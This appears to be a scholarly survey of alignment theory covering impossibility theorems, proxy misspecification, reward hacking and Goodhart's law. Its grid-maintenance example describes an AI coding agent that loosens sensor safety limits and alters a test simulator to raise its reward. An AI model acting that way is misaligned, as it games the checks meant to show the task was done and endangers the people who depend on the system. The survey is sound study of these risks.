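Thorstad, drawing on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, concludes that nobody can show that AI will seek power in a worrying sense without making substantial assumptions about the AI. Some theorists hope to get those assumptions from the study of training. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently in new situations. They conclude that ordinary testing can't give enough assurance, and that researchers need to understand how the structure of the data shapes that of the network. In *Learning Theory*, Britain's AI Security Institute also aims to use the factors that influence learning as means of control. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is looking for formal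 explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour.

Such work answers much of Ngo's complaint because it starts from the systems people train. But it lacks some of the generality that made the older theorems attractive. A result about how today's networks learn may not apply to a system that learns in another way, whereas an information bound applies to both kinds of system.

Some researchers are pursuing both kinds of theory in one organization. Members of the AI Security Institute's alignment team and of Timaeus, a research group that studies how networks learn, founded Resolution to automate alignment research on a theoretical basis. In 2026, a group that works on the theory of ideal agents joined them. Its members announced the move in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, adding that they did not necessarily endorse everything else Resolution does.

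## The view that general results are design constraints

MIRI and its critics disagree mainly about whether theorems about ideal agents predict what real systems will do, but a theorem can be useful without predicting anything. If no system can have properties A, B and C together, anyone who wants all three has to give one up, and can start deciding which before the system exists.

Physicists already treat some of their results this way. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a "no-go theorem" as a proof that a set of assumptions conflicts with a theory's predictions, so physicists must abandon at least one of the assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy recommend a similar approach in AI safety. They think impossibility theorems can guide the search for a solution even while nobody knows what it looks like, and that this may be the most prudent way to start on problems that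 will take a long time to solve.

### Dropping an assumption

The method has four steps:

1. List everything the theorem assumes about the system and its surroundings, along with everything it requires the system to do.
2. Drop or weaken one item, so that the proof no longer applies.
3. State what this costs the people who will use the system.
4. Check that engineers can build the weakened system and test it.

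The fourth step is necessary because getting around one proof doesn't show that a solution exists. Another proof may rule out the weakened system too, or the system may require an impractical amount of resources.

The method has worked well in distributed computing, the study of how separate machines cooperate. Suppose a bank keeps two accounts on different computers, and a customer moves money from one to the other. The computers must agree on whether to record the transfer, because if only one does, money appears or disappears. This is easy if the computers and the network never fail. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), asked what happens if one machine may crash.

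In Fischer and colleagues' model, each machine starts with a vote of 0 or 1 and follows a deterministic program, one that makes no random choices. Every message eventually arrives, but it may take any length of time, and the machines have no common clock. At most one machine may stop, without warning. The program must meet three weak requirements: no two machines decide differently, both decisions are possible, and at least one machine eventually decides. Fischer and colleagues proved that no program meets all three. They set no limit on how much a machine can store or compute between messages, so the theorem holds however fast the machines are.

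The proof first shows that at least one starting state is "open", meaning that the system could still end in either decision. If no starting state were open, the votes would always fix the outcome. The starting states can be arranged in a chain in which each differs from the next in one machine's vote, so somewhere in the chain two neighbours would have to lead to opposite decisions. But if the machine whose vote differs crashed at once, the others would receive the same information in both cases and have to decide the same way, which is a contradiction.

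Fischer and colleagues then show that an open system can always receive its next message and stay open, if the message is delayed long enough. If this were false, the decision would at some point depend on what a single machine did next, such as which of two messages it received first. That machine could then crash, and the others couldn't find out what it had done. Repeating the step forever gives a run in which no machine crashes and every message arrives, but no machine ever decides. The possibility of a crash can prevent a decision even when no crash happens, because a machine that hears nothing from another can't tell whether the other has crashed or is only slow.

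### Ways around the theorem

Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result didn't show that such problems can't be solved in practice. They suggested making more realistic assumptions about timing, or weakening the requirement, for example by requiring a decision only with probability 1.

They first presented the theorem in March 1983, and later that year Michael Ben-Or published a protocol that gives up determinism. When the votes don't produce a decision, the machines flip coins and try again. An endless run is still possible, but its probability is zero. For instance, five fair coins all match one time in 16, so the chance that they never match in 100 rounds is under 0.2 per cent. In *Distributed Consensus* (2014), the engineer Marc Brooker calls this beating impossibility with probability one. But nobody can name a time by which the machines will certainly have decided.

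In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer weakened the timing assumption instead. They allowed the network to be unreliable for an unknown period, after which message delays stay below some limit. Their protocol makes repeated attempts, each led by one machine. The leader looks for a value that a majority can accept, sends the machines a request to lock it, and decides on it once a majority has done so. Any two majorities share at least one machine, which prevents a later leader from choosing a conflicting value. No two machines ever decide differently, however unreliable the network is. But they may have to wait indefinitely for the network to become reliable, and more than half of them must keep working.

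Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, describes this protocol as a precursor of Paxos, an algorithm whose variants engineers now use widely. She and other colleagues also found a third workaround, letting the machines agree approximately on a number. This might suit the altimeters on an aircraft, but it doesn't suit a bank, which must record a transfer either in full or not at all.

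Which requirement to relax therefore depends on the system's purpose, which the theorem doesn't specify. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) makes the same point about no-go theorems in general, including Arrow's theorem on collective choice. It argues that people can build better models once they notice the difference between a theorem's formal goal and their own purpose.

### A thesis on impossibility as specification

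In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) applies this way of thinking to language models. Guo counts a negative result as a "design specification" if designers can compute in advance where the limit lies, know how much performance they lose by crossing it, and have a rule for what to do when they reach it.

Guo lists sixteen such results. The main one concerns how many reasoning steps a language model can take before its accuracy collapses. Guo puts this "horizon" at 19 to 31 steps, based on measurements of twelve openly available models, from GPT-2 to Qwen 2.5. The rule is to let the model reason unaided up to the horizon, add repeated checks up to twice that depth, and use an external tool, such as a planning program, for anything longer.

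The proof gives an upper bound that grows in proportion to the model's number of layers, but it leaves the constant unspecified, so it doesn't supply those numbers. The formula designers would use comes from fitting a curve to the twelve models, and it grows more slowly. Going from 32 layers to 64 doubles the proved bound but raises the fitted estimate by only 20 per cent. A designer who applies the rule to a new kind of model is therefore relying on a measured trend that may not continue.

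Guo says the approach would fail if no definition of a specification can exclude trivial negative results while still covering the main examples. Guo says it would also fail if one of those examples turns out to be only a rule of thumb, or if combining two results gives no stronger guarantee than the results give separately. Guo proved two combinations and reports being unable to prove another.

Guo adds that the claim that impossibility results are design rules would be weakened by a result from which designers could learn only to "avoid this problem entirely". Guo knows of no such result in the four areas the thesis covers. This test is too easy to pass, because one can nearly always word advice to avoid a problem as a rule for handling it. For example, one of the sixteen rules is to give an external tool any task that the network's architecture can't express, which amounts to not using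 the network for that task.

### When the advice is worth having

Anyone can turn a negative theorem into advice after the fact. A proof that nobody can do X becomes a rule to do something else, which may tell builders nothing new. Guo reports seeing the thesis's results as obstacles for most of the doctorate, and noticing only while writing the thesis that each already came with an engineering rule. Guo then used the idea deliberately to frame one new theorem. A stricter test is whether the advice rules out a design that somebody would otherwise have tried, or a promise about a design that somebody would otherwise have made.

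The 1985 theorem passes this test. Lynch recalls that systems researchers were designing algorithms for problems like the bank's and arguing informally that the algorithms worked. The theorem seemed to imply that the algorithms must be wrong, and some leading researchers had to go over the proof several times before they believed it. *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), a post on the blog The Paper Trail, says the theorem settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years. But Fischer and colleagues noted that the protocols then in use all seemed to have a period during which one slow machine could hold up everything, and that many people already believed this was unavoidable, so the result was less surprising in that respect.

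Engineers kept working on the problem despite the theorem. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, observed that most developers will keep trying to do what has been proved impossible, because their goals are flexible. She thought an impossibility proof might make them clarify what they claim their systems achieve. The test should therefore cover promises as well as designs. Developers who can no longer promise that their machines will always decide have to state the conditions under which the machines will.

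Another of Lynch's examples is a weaker case for the method. With Yishay Mansour and Alan Fekete, she proved that certain protocols can't deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets. Network designers found this natural, almost folk wisdom, so it probably ruled out little that they would have tried. But the proof exposed an assumption that Lynch doubted they would have noticed, a limit on how many packets each message needs even in the best case. Other researchers then found a protocol that works without this limit, but it needs more packets for each successive message, so it keeps getting slower and has no practical use.

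A theorem can also discourage people from trying something that would have worked. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) describes a set of proofs that were supposed to rule out completing quantum mechanics with "hidden variables", extra facts that determine the outcome of each measurement. David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory in 1952, and in 1964 the physicist John Bell pointed out that the proofs did not rule such theories out.

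Bell's theorem is about theories in which no influence travels faster than light. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some results of this type lose their force when the question is what people can build. For example, an engineer who wants an ordinary computer to reproduce quantum statistics can let its parts exchange messages, which Bell's setting excludes.

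Guo's claim about fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) does better on the stricter test than the rule about external tools. Developers often respond to poor reasoning with more training, and Guo argues that past the horizon this can recover only a small part of the lost accuracy. In an experiment on one model with 8 billion parameters, training on 5,000 worked solutions recovered 3.2 percentage points of accuracy at twice the horizon. Under the main rival explanation, the recovery should have been at least 30 per cent. However, the theorem depends on a further assumption about the tasks and covers only models that reason unaided. Guo leaves open whether a similar limit applies to a model that learns when to call a tool.

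### Applying the method to alignment

The method suits inconsistency results best, because they come with a list of properties to choose from, and researchers have used it to find designs for agents that accept being shut down. It also works for some information bounds. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out inferring people's values from records of their behaviour alone, which engineers might well have tried. Engineers who add assumptions risk getting them wrong.

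Other theorems are less useful to designers. A tendency result mainly gives them a reason to find an exception, and they can't use a limit result to work out how far it is safe to go.

Even for inconsistency results, the comparison with distributed computing weakens at the fourth step. Engineers write a protocol's rules and can measure how long messages take on a real network, but nobody writes a trained model's preferences. A designer may decide that an agent should care about more than results, contrary to one of Thornley's assumptions, but have no reliable way to train a network to do so or to check that the training worked. Ngo's objection to theorems about ideal agents therefore also applies to this use of them.

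The choice of what to give up also matters more when failure is dangerous. Dwork and colleagues chose to put agreement ahead of reaching a decision, so when the network behaves worse than expected, the machines wait and the bank's records stay consistent. An AI developer trading helpfulness against harmlessness could similarly have the system do nothing in uncertain cases. That would be much less reassuring in a system that people depend on to act, such as one that runs a power grid.

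## Must optimizing an imperfect measure end in disaster?

Any objective that engineers write down or train into a system will differ somewhat from what people want. Several theorems describe the worst case when an optimizer pursues such an objective without limit, and it is usually very bad. But nobody has proved that every imperfect measure leads to that outcome, and each theorem has at least one assumption that a real system might not satisfy.

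### A measure that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit something people care about. Its model describes the world as a list of attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. A robot changes the world to raise a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

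Their example is a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and they want to maximize the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and because users' attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers settle on a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. If the system shifts attention evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

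Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly without reducing its score, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

How bad this is depends on how low the minimum is. A second theorem assumes that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or very bad for people. Then for any level of utility, however low, optimization ends below that level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. To prove this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take the state with the highest proxy score among those at or above the chosen level. The robot can beat that score by giving up a little more of the omitted attribute, so it must end up below that level.

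Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this assumption is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold even when optimizing a proxy makes people better off. Suppose people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither can be negative, and resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Optimizing a proxy that includes only happiness produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world starts with 3 units of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 units of each, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't fall below zero and so the loss is limited. The assumption is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

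Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if the proxy omits an attribute that is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When the condition holds and the robot settles in a final state, people end up worse off than if it had done nothing. For example, a university department might maximize its number of publications until the papers have no significance, and no number of papers would make up for that. This condition is easier to judge in a particular case than the original, but it supports a weaker conclusion, since "worse than today" may be far from a disaster. Like the original, it describes only the long run.

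Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that nobody ever corrects the proxy. They show that the robot can keep improving things if people replace the proxy at regular intervals, always choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment relative to the resources those attributes use. The robot must also waste nothing and not change the world faster than people can react. Alternatively, the robot could leave every omitted attribute as it is, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain for people. Neth replies that choosing the right attributes would require people to measure all of them, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy.

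### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable once randomized policies are allowed, and their theorem doesn't depend on limited resources or omitted attributes.

The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over every action in every state, of that action's reward times how often the policy leads to it, with later occasions counting for less. A policy is therefore a point in a space whose coordinates are these frequencies, and a reward function is a direction in which value rises. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. An agent can take that step when the available policies fill a region of the space. This is why randomizing makes the household robot's attic-and-bedroom proxy hackable.

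Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because those policies also fill a region. A finite list of policies is different, because the policies are isolated points and a reward function can often rotate slightly without changing how it ranks them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a claim by Skalse and colleagues that every finite list with at least two distinguishable policies allows a proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true objective. The claim fails if the list has only two policies, since a proxy that isn't indifferent between them must rank them either in the same order as the true objective or in reverse.

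The theorem's weakness is that its definition of hackability includes every reversal, even small ones that an optimizer is unlikely to make. For example, the robot's attic-and-bedroom proxy is hackable, but optimizing it completely does little harm. The robot always cleans both of those rooms, so the true score is at least 2 out of 3 whatever happens in the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable under it even if the only reversals involve complicated behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but would be very good for people. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They conclude that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

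*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to agents that have the right reward function but an inaccurate model of how the world works. If the policies fill a region, any model that ranks them differently from reality, without ranking them all equally, will rank some policy above one that is actually better. The paper also bounds the size of this error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most δ. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. If the model rates one policy above another by more than H²δ, then the second policy can't actually be better by more than H²δ. With δ at 0.0001, this limit is 0.01 for an agent that looks 10 steps ahead and 1 for an agent that looks 100 steps ahead. As a share of the largest possible total reward, the limit is still ten times higher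 for the second agent.

### One wrong state is enough

Cross and colleagues ask how closely an agent's values must match people's to rule out the worst outcome. Their simplest model has finitely many states, which people and the agent each value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). Training guarantees only that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a fraction β of the states. A proxy is catastrophic if every optimizer that pursues it ends up, in the limit, in the states people value least.

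If people don't value all states equally and consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. Below that threshold, the agent can't value even one state wrongly, so its values are the same as people's. At the threshold, a proxy can match people's values on every state except the worst, which it gives a value of 1. The agent then values that state most, so strong enough optimization will almost certainly bring it about.

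The railway example has four states, so the threshold is a quarter. The table lists the values of people, of the agent that Cross and colleagues describe, and of another agent for comparison.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Agent wrong about one setting | Agent slightly wrong about all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
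| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The agent that is right about three of the four settings crashes the trains, while the agent that is wrong about all four sends both trains straight on, which is what people want. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and an error about just one could be enough to cause a disaster.

Matters improve slightly if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then misjudge every perfect state too, because otherwise an optimizer might settle in one. If people use at least three different values, the threshold becomes the number of perfect states plus one, divided by the total number of states. With one perfect state out of four, it rises from a quarter to a half.

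In a continuous world the threshold disappears. Cross and colleagues' proof constructs an agent whose values match people's except for a spike at the worst point, high enough that the agent prefers that point to all others. The spike can be arbitrarily narrow, so the agent can pass any test that only limits how often its values are far from people's.

These results assume that training limits how many states the agent misjudges, but not how badly it misjudges them. If the agent's values were instead never wrong by more than 0.1, it could overrate its favourite state by at most 0.1 and underrate people's favourite by at most 0.1. Even unlimited optimization would then leave people at most 0.2 worse off than in their favourite state. The comparison agent in the table satisfies this condition and causes them no loss. But developers can examine only a small share of the situations a capable agent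 could bring about, so in practice their evidence is much closer to the weaker guarantee.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if it leads to the worst available state, even when that state is only a little worse than the others. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents. The first knows nothing about the world or about what people want, like the untrained robot that falls over. The second knows the world perfectly but maximizes a reward function unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues assume that the second agent usually does far more harm, because it can rearrange the world and most arrangements are bad for people. They define a catastrophe as any expected result below a chosen threshold between the expected results of these two agents.

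Suppose a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its reward depends on how few outages there are and on whether the software passes simulated tests. An agent that does nothing leaves the grid running as before, and one that acts at random is unlikely to write a change that its colleagues accept. But an extremely capable agent can find ways to increase its reward that make the grid less safe. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent can prevent them by loosening the limits, and it can pass the tests by altering the simulator, which may lead to a catastrophic blackout. Developers can forbid any trick they have thought of, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list in advance.

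Their main theorem measures this difficulty in bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) In the simplest version, each outcome is safe with probability s, independently of the others. The agent can attain each outcome with probability a, and the designer doesn't know which ones when specifying the objective. For a fully capable agent to reach a safe outcome with probability at least v, where v is greater than s, the proxy must contain at least this many bits about what people want:

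(1/a) × [v·log₂(v/s) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

The part in square brackets grows as it becomes harder to pick out one safe outcome among many unsafe ones. The factor 1/a appears because that outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to provide alternatives. If the agent can attain one outcome in a thousand, the designer needs a list of about a thousand safe ones.

Suppose that one outcome in a million is safe, that one in a million is attainable, and that the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The formula gives about 9 million bits, or just over a megabyte, roughly the text of two novels. If only one outcome in a trillion is attainable, it gives about a terabyte. So the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe objective is impractical. Marklund and colleagues conclude that it is impractical because they estimate that describing a single outcome for the coding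 agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives.

The weakest assumption is that outcomes are independent, so that learning that one is bad gives no information about any other. People's values aren't like that, since someone who knows that blacking out one city is bad can infer that blacking out another is too. Marklund and colleagues address this by grouping similar outcomes and letting the agent generalize perfectly within each group. They argue that the number of alternatives may stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But they still assume that the groups are independent, which rules out any general principle that applies across groups. If a few such principles exclude most disasters, a designer may need far fewer bits than the theorem implies. Language models also learn from terabytes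 of human writing, some of which is information about what people want.

The theorem covers only objectives that score outcomes and that designers fix before the agent learns about its surroundings. It doesn't apply to an agent trained to imitate human actions, or to one that keeps asking people what they want.

### Why the danger grows with capability

In these models, a bad proxy does its worst harm only if the optimizer is strong enough to find the states where the proxy is wrong. Marklund and colleagues show that a suitably limited agent can do better than the harmless baseline, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from an even mixture of the best policies that someone could choose without any information. The agent may depart from this mixture to raise its proxy score, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the departure. For some proxy and some level of optimization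 pressure, the agent then does better than the mixture, provided that some of the mixture's policies may be better than others in the actual world.

Light optimization pressure makes policies with high proxy scores slightly more likely. This helps people if those policies are better on average, so a proxy can be useful even if it is badly wrong about a few of them. Under very strong pressure the average no longer matters, because the agent chooses the policy with the highest proxy score, and the proxy may be badly wrong about that policy. Like the theorems about disaster, Goldilocks' Law is only an existence result, so it doesn't specify which proxy a developer should use or how much pressure to apply.

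A developer who tests a proxy on a weak agent may therefore see good results and trust the proxy too much. Skalse and colleagues worry that this can happen when simple behaviour is good for people but scores low on the proxy. An agent may learn such behaviour early in training, when all seems well, and later abandon it for something that scores higher. For this reason, Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization pressure rather than designs that depend entirely on getting the agent's values right before deployment.

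But greater capability doesn't make every imperfect proxy dangerous. The railway agent whose values are all slightly wrong sends the trains straight on no matter how powerful it is. Greater capability matters when it lets an agent reach or discover states that the proxy seriously overrates.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy might include everything people care about but use a simpler formula, for example by giving equal weight to attributes that people weight differently. Such a proxy would still give every attribute some value.

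Cross and colleagues respond with a theorem about proxies of this kind, which they call tradeoff proxies. If the set of possible states is bounded, then for every state in which nothing can increase unless something else decreases, some tradeoff proxy leads to that state. The worst result is therefore whichever of these states people value least. In their example, a restaurant's agent cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but some proxy that rises with both leads it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

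This answers Neth's objection but also shows that including every attribute gives protection. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, no tradeoff proxy leads to a state with neither, because more of both is possible. At worst, a tradeoff proxy leads to a state with a value of 4.25, the same as a proxy that omits beauty. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst state of all only if some possible state is neither better in every respect nor worse in every respect than any other (allowing ties), and Cross and colleagues admit that this is not very natural.

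The size of the error matters too. In Neth's example, people weight happiness and beauty equally. The table shows the result of unlimited optimization when the proxy overweights happiness.

| Weight on happiness relative to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
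| 20 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight deprives people of less than 3 per cent of what they could have had. The weight would have to be wrong by a factor of about twenty to do as much harm as leaving beauty out altogether. These figures depend on how quickly each good becomes harder to produce as more of it is made. If happiness and beauty could replace one another at a constant rate, even a small error in the weights could lead to a world with all of one and none of the other.

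### Whether training would find a bad proxy

Cross and colleagues say that their narrow spike isn't particularly natural and that they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if training provides a strong guarantee. Calculating the chance of a disaster would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy.

The answer can change completely with that distribution. Suppose the railway agent misjudges exactly one of the four settings, each equally likely, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. It will crash the trains only if it misjudges the crash setting and values it above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5 per cent. Unlimited optimization gives people an average value of 0.83, compared with 0.5 from setting the switches at random. This agent is well worth having unless a crash is much worse than the scale implies.

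Now suppose there are 20 switches and the agent misjudges 1 per cent of the million or so settings, about 10,000, in the same random way. It gives roughly a thousand of these a value above 0.9. If people value no setting above 0.9, the setting the agent rates highest will almost certainly be one it misjudged. Since the errors are random, people effectively get a random draw from all the settings. If most settings cause crashes, the agent will probably cause one too, although nobody chose its errors to be harmful.

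Real errors aren't random, because training favours some functions over others. Cross and colleagues mention evidence that machine learning tends to produce simple functions, which might make a narrow spike at the worst possible point unlikely. But they note that simplicity depends on how functions are described, and that changing the description can make any particular function likely or unlikely. They would need to know more about the training process to calculate a probability.

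Some simple errors are also harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a proxy that gives some reward for an intermediate goal, which is useful only because it leads to the final one. In the main example, reaching the final goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there and never reaching the final goal. This mistake is much more natural than a spike, since people often come to value money or status for its own sake, but the example doesn't show how often training produces it.

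*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes experiments with nine hand-built proxies in four simulated environments. Some proxies gave the wrong weight to something people cared about, some measured it in the wrong way, and others measured it only in part of the environment. The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true objective. Skalse and colleagues report that five of the nine led to reward hacking. This shows that harmful proxies occur in experiments as well as in theory, but the researchers chose these proxies to study misspecification, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary training goes wrong.

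## Can theory say how much optimization is too much?

A developer can't use a worst-case theorem to work out how far to trust a particular proxy, so some theorists have tried treating the proxy's error as random. If they know how often errors of each size occur, they can calculate how good an outcome to expect from a high score, and sometimes the point beyond which a higher score no longer predicts a better outcome.

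### True value plus error

Suppose each option an optimizer can choose has a true value V and a proxy score U = V + X, where X is an error. An option may score highly because it is good or because its error is large and positive.

In the simplest case V and X are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a formula that takes this form when both averages are 0:

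expected V, given U = u: u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

With equal variances, an option's expected true value is half its score, so an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Someone who took that score literally would be disappointed, but a higher score would still mean a better option on average.

This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. The table compares the normal error with an error whose probability density is (2/π)/(1 + x²)². The second error also has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, but it produces extreme values far more often.

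| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

When the value and the error are both normally distributed, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a value of 0 and an error of 10. With the heavy-tailed error, a value of 0 and an error of 10 is instead about 18,000 times as likely as the even split. In that case, selecting for very high scores mostly selects for large errors, and the expected true value falls back towards 0, the average for options picked at random.

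Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this happens whenever V and X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, given some technical conditions. The outcome is milder than in the worst-case theorems, because people end up with an average option instead of the worst one. But an average option can still be terrible if, as Marklund and colleagues assume, most arrangements of the world are bad for people.

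### Benign, weak and strong

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, called Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a third regime and redefined the other two by what happens to the expected true value as the score rises towards its limit:

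- In the benign regime, the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring options approaches zero, but the expected true value still rises to its maximum. Two independent normal distributions are an example.
- In the weak regime, the expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum.
- In the strong regime, the expected true value falls to its minimum.

The heavy-tailed error in the table is a weak case by the 2025 definition, because the expected true value falls only to the average. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call it strong, because among the top-scoring options, those with higher scores tend to be worse.

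In another weak case, true value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. The expected true value rises with the score and then levels off instead of declining. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula gives a plateau of 0.9 if the average error is 0.1, and 0.58 if the average error is 1.

A strong case by the 2025 definition is easier to construct when the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built an example where the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of true value, but a heavier tail where true value is lower. Enough optimization then drives the expected true value down without limit, because very bad options produce the most extreme scores.

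The rule that heavier tails are worse can also fail when the error depends on true value. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors occur mostly where true value is low, and the expected true value falls towards its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail. Even light tails don't guarantee a good result if the error is dependent. Kwa and colleagues describe a normally distributed error that appears only when true value is between −1 and 1. Nearly all extremely high scores then come from that middle range, so further optimization can't find the best options.

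### Where the decline begins

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations suggest that, for some heavy-tailed errors, selecting a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the initial correlation between the proxy and true value. The limit is roughly the top half of options when the correlation is 0.9, and the top 14 per cent when it is 0.99. Taking the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

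These alarming figures come from a case in which true value has a fixed maximum. Once selection has reached options near that maximum, only the error can raise the score much further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a case in which true value has a heavy tail, though lighter than the error's. The same rule would have put the limit at about the top 1 in 256, but the decline began only at about the top 1 in 4 million. If true value and error are independent and normally distributed, the decline never begins.

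So a developer who knows only the correlation can't find the limit. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from this kind of uncertainty that governments or developers need to limit the optimization of general-purpose AI before anyone knows where the breaking point is. They also think the strong regime is plausibly the default, because the better outcomes require narrow conditions. That doesn't follow without a reason to think real errors rarely meet those conditions. Their case for caution is better, but in practice anyone who can't calculate the breaking point also can't calculate a limit just below it.

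### Penalties for moving away from the original model

Developers already limit optimization when they train language models on human feedback. They train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its score as the proxy. They then usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy P and the original policy Q:

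KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum covers every possible output x. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs that the original rarely produced. If the original model gave a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts and the new one always gives it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Researchers hope that a model that stays close to the original will produce only the kinds of answers that the reward model can score accurately.

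Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. For any target, however high, some policy has an average reward above the target and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. Suppose that under the original policy, an error of at least t has a probability of 1/t³, and the new policy raises this to 10/t:

| Size of error t | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
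|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | at least 10 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | at least 10 | 0.0003 |

The second policy behaves almost exactly like the original, except for very rare outputs with enormous errors, so its higher reward brings people almost no benefit. If the original probability were instead light-tailed, e^(−t), both changes would have a divergence of about 10.

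The theorem covers text generation, but it establishes only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which might still produce good results. They worry more about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence near a fixed level. A bounded reward would rule out the problem, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

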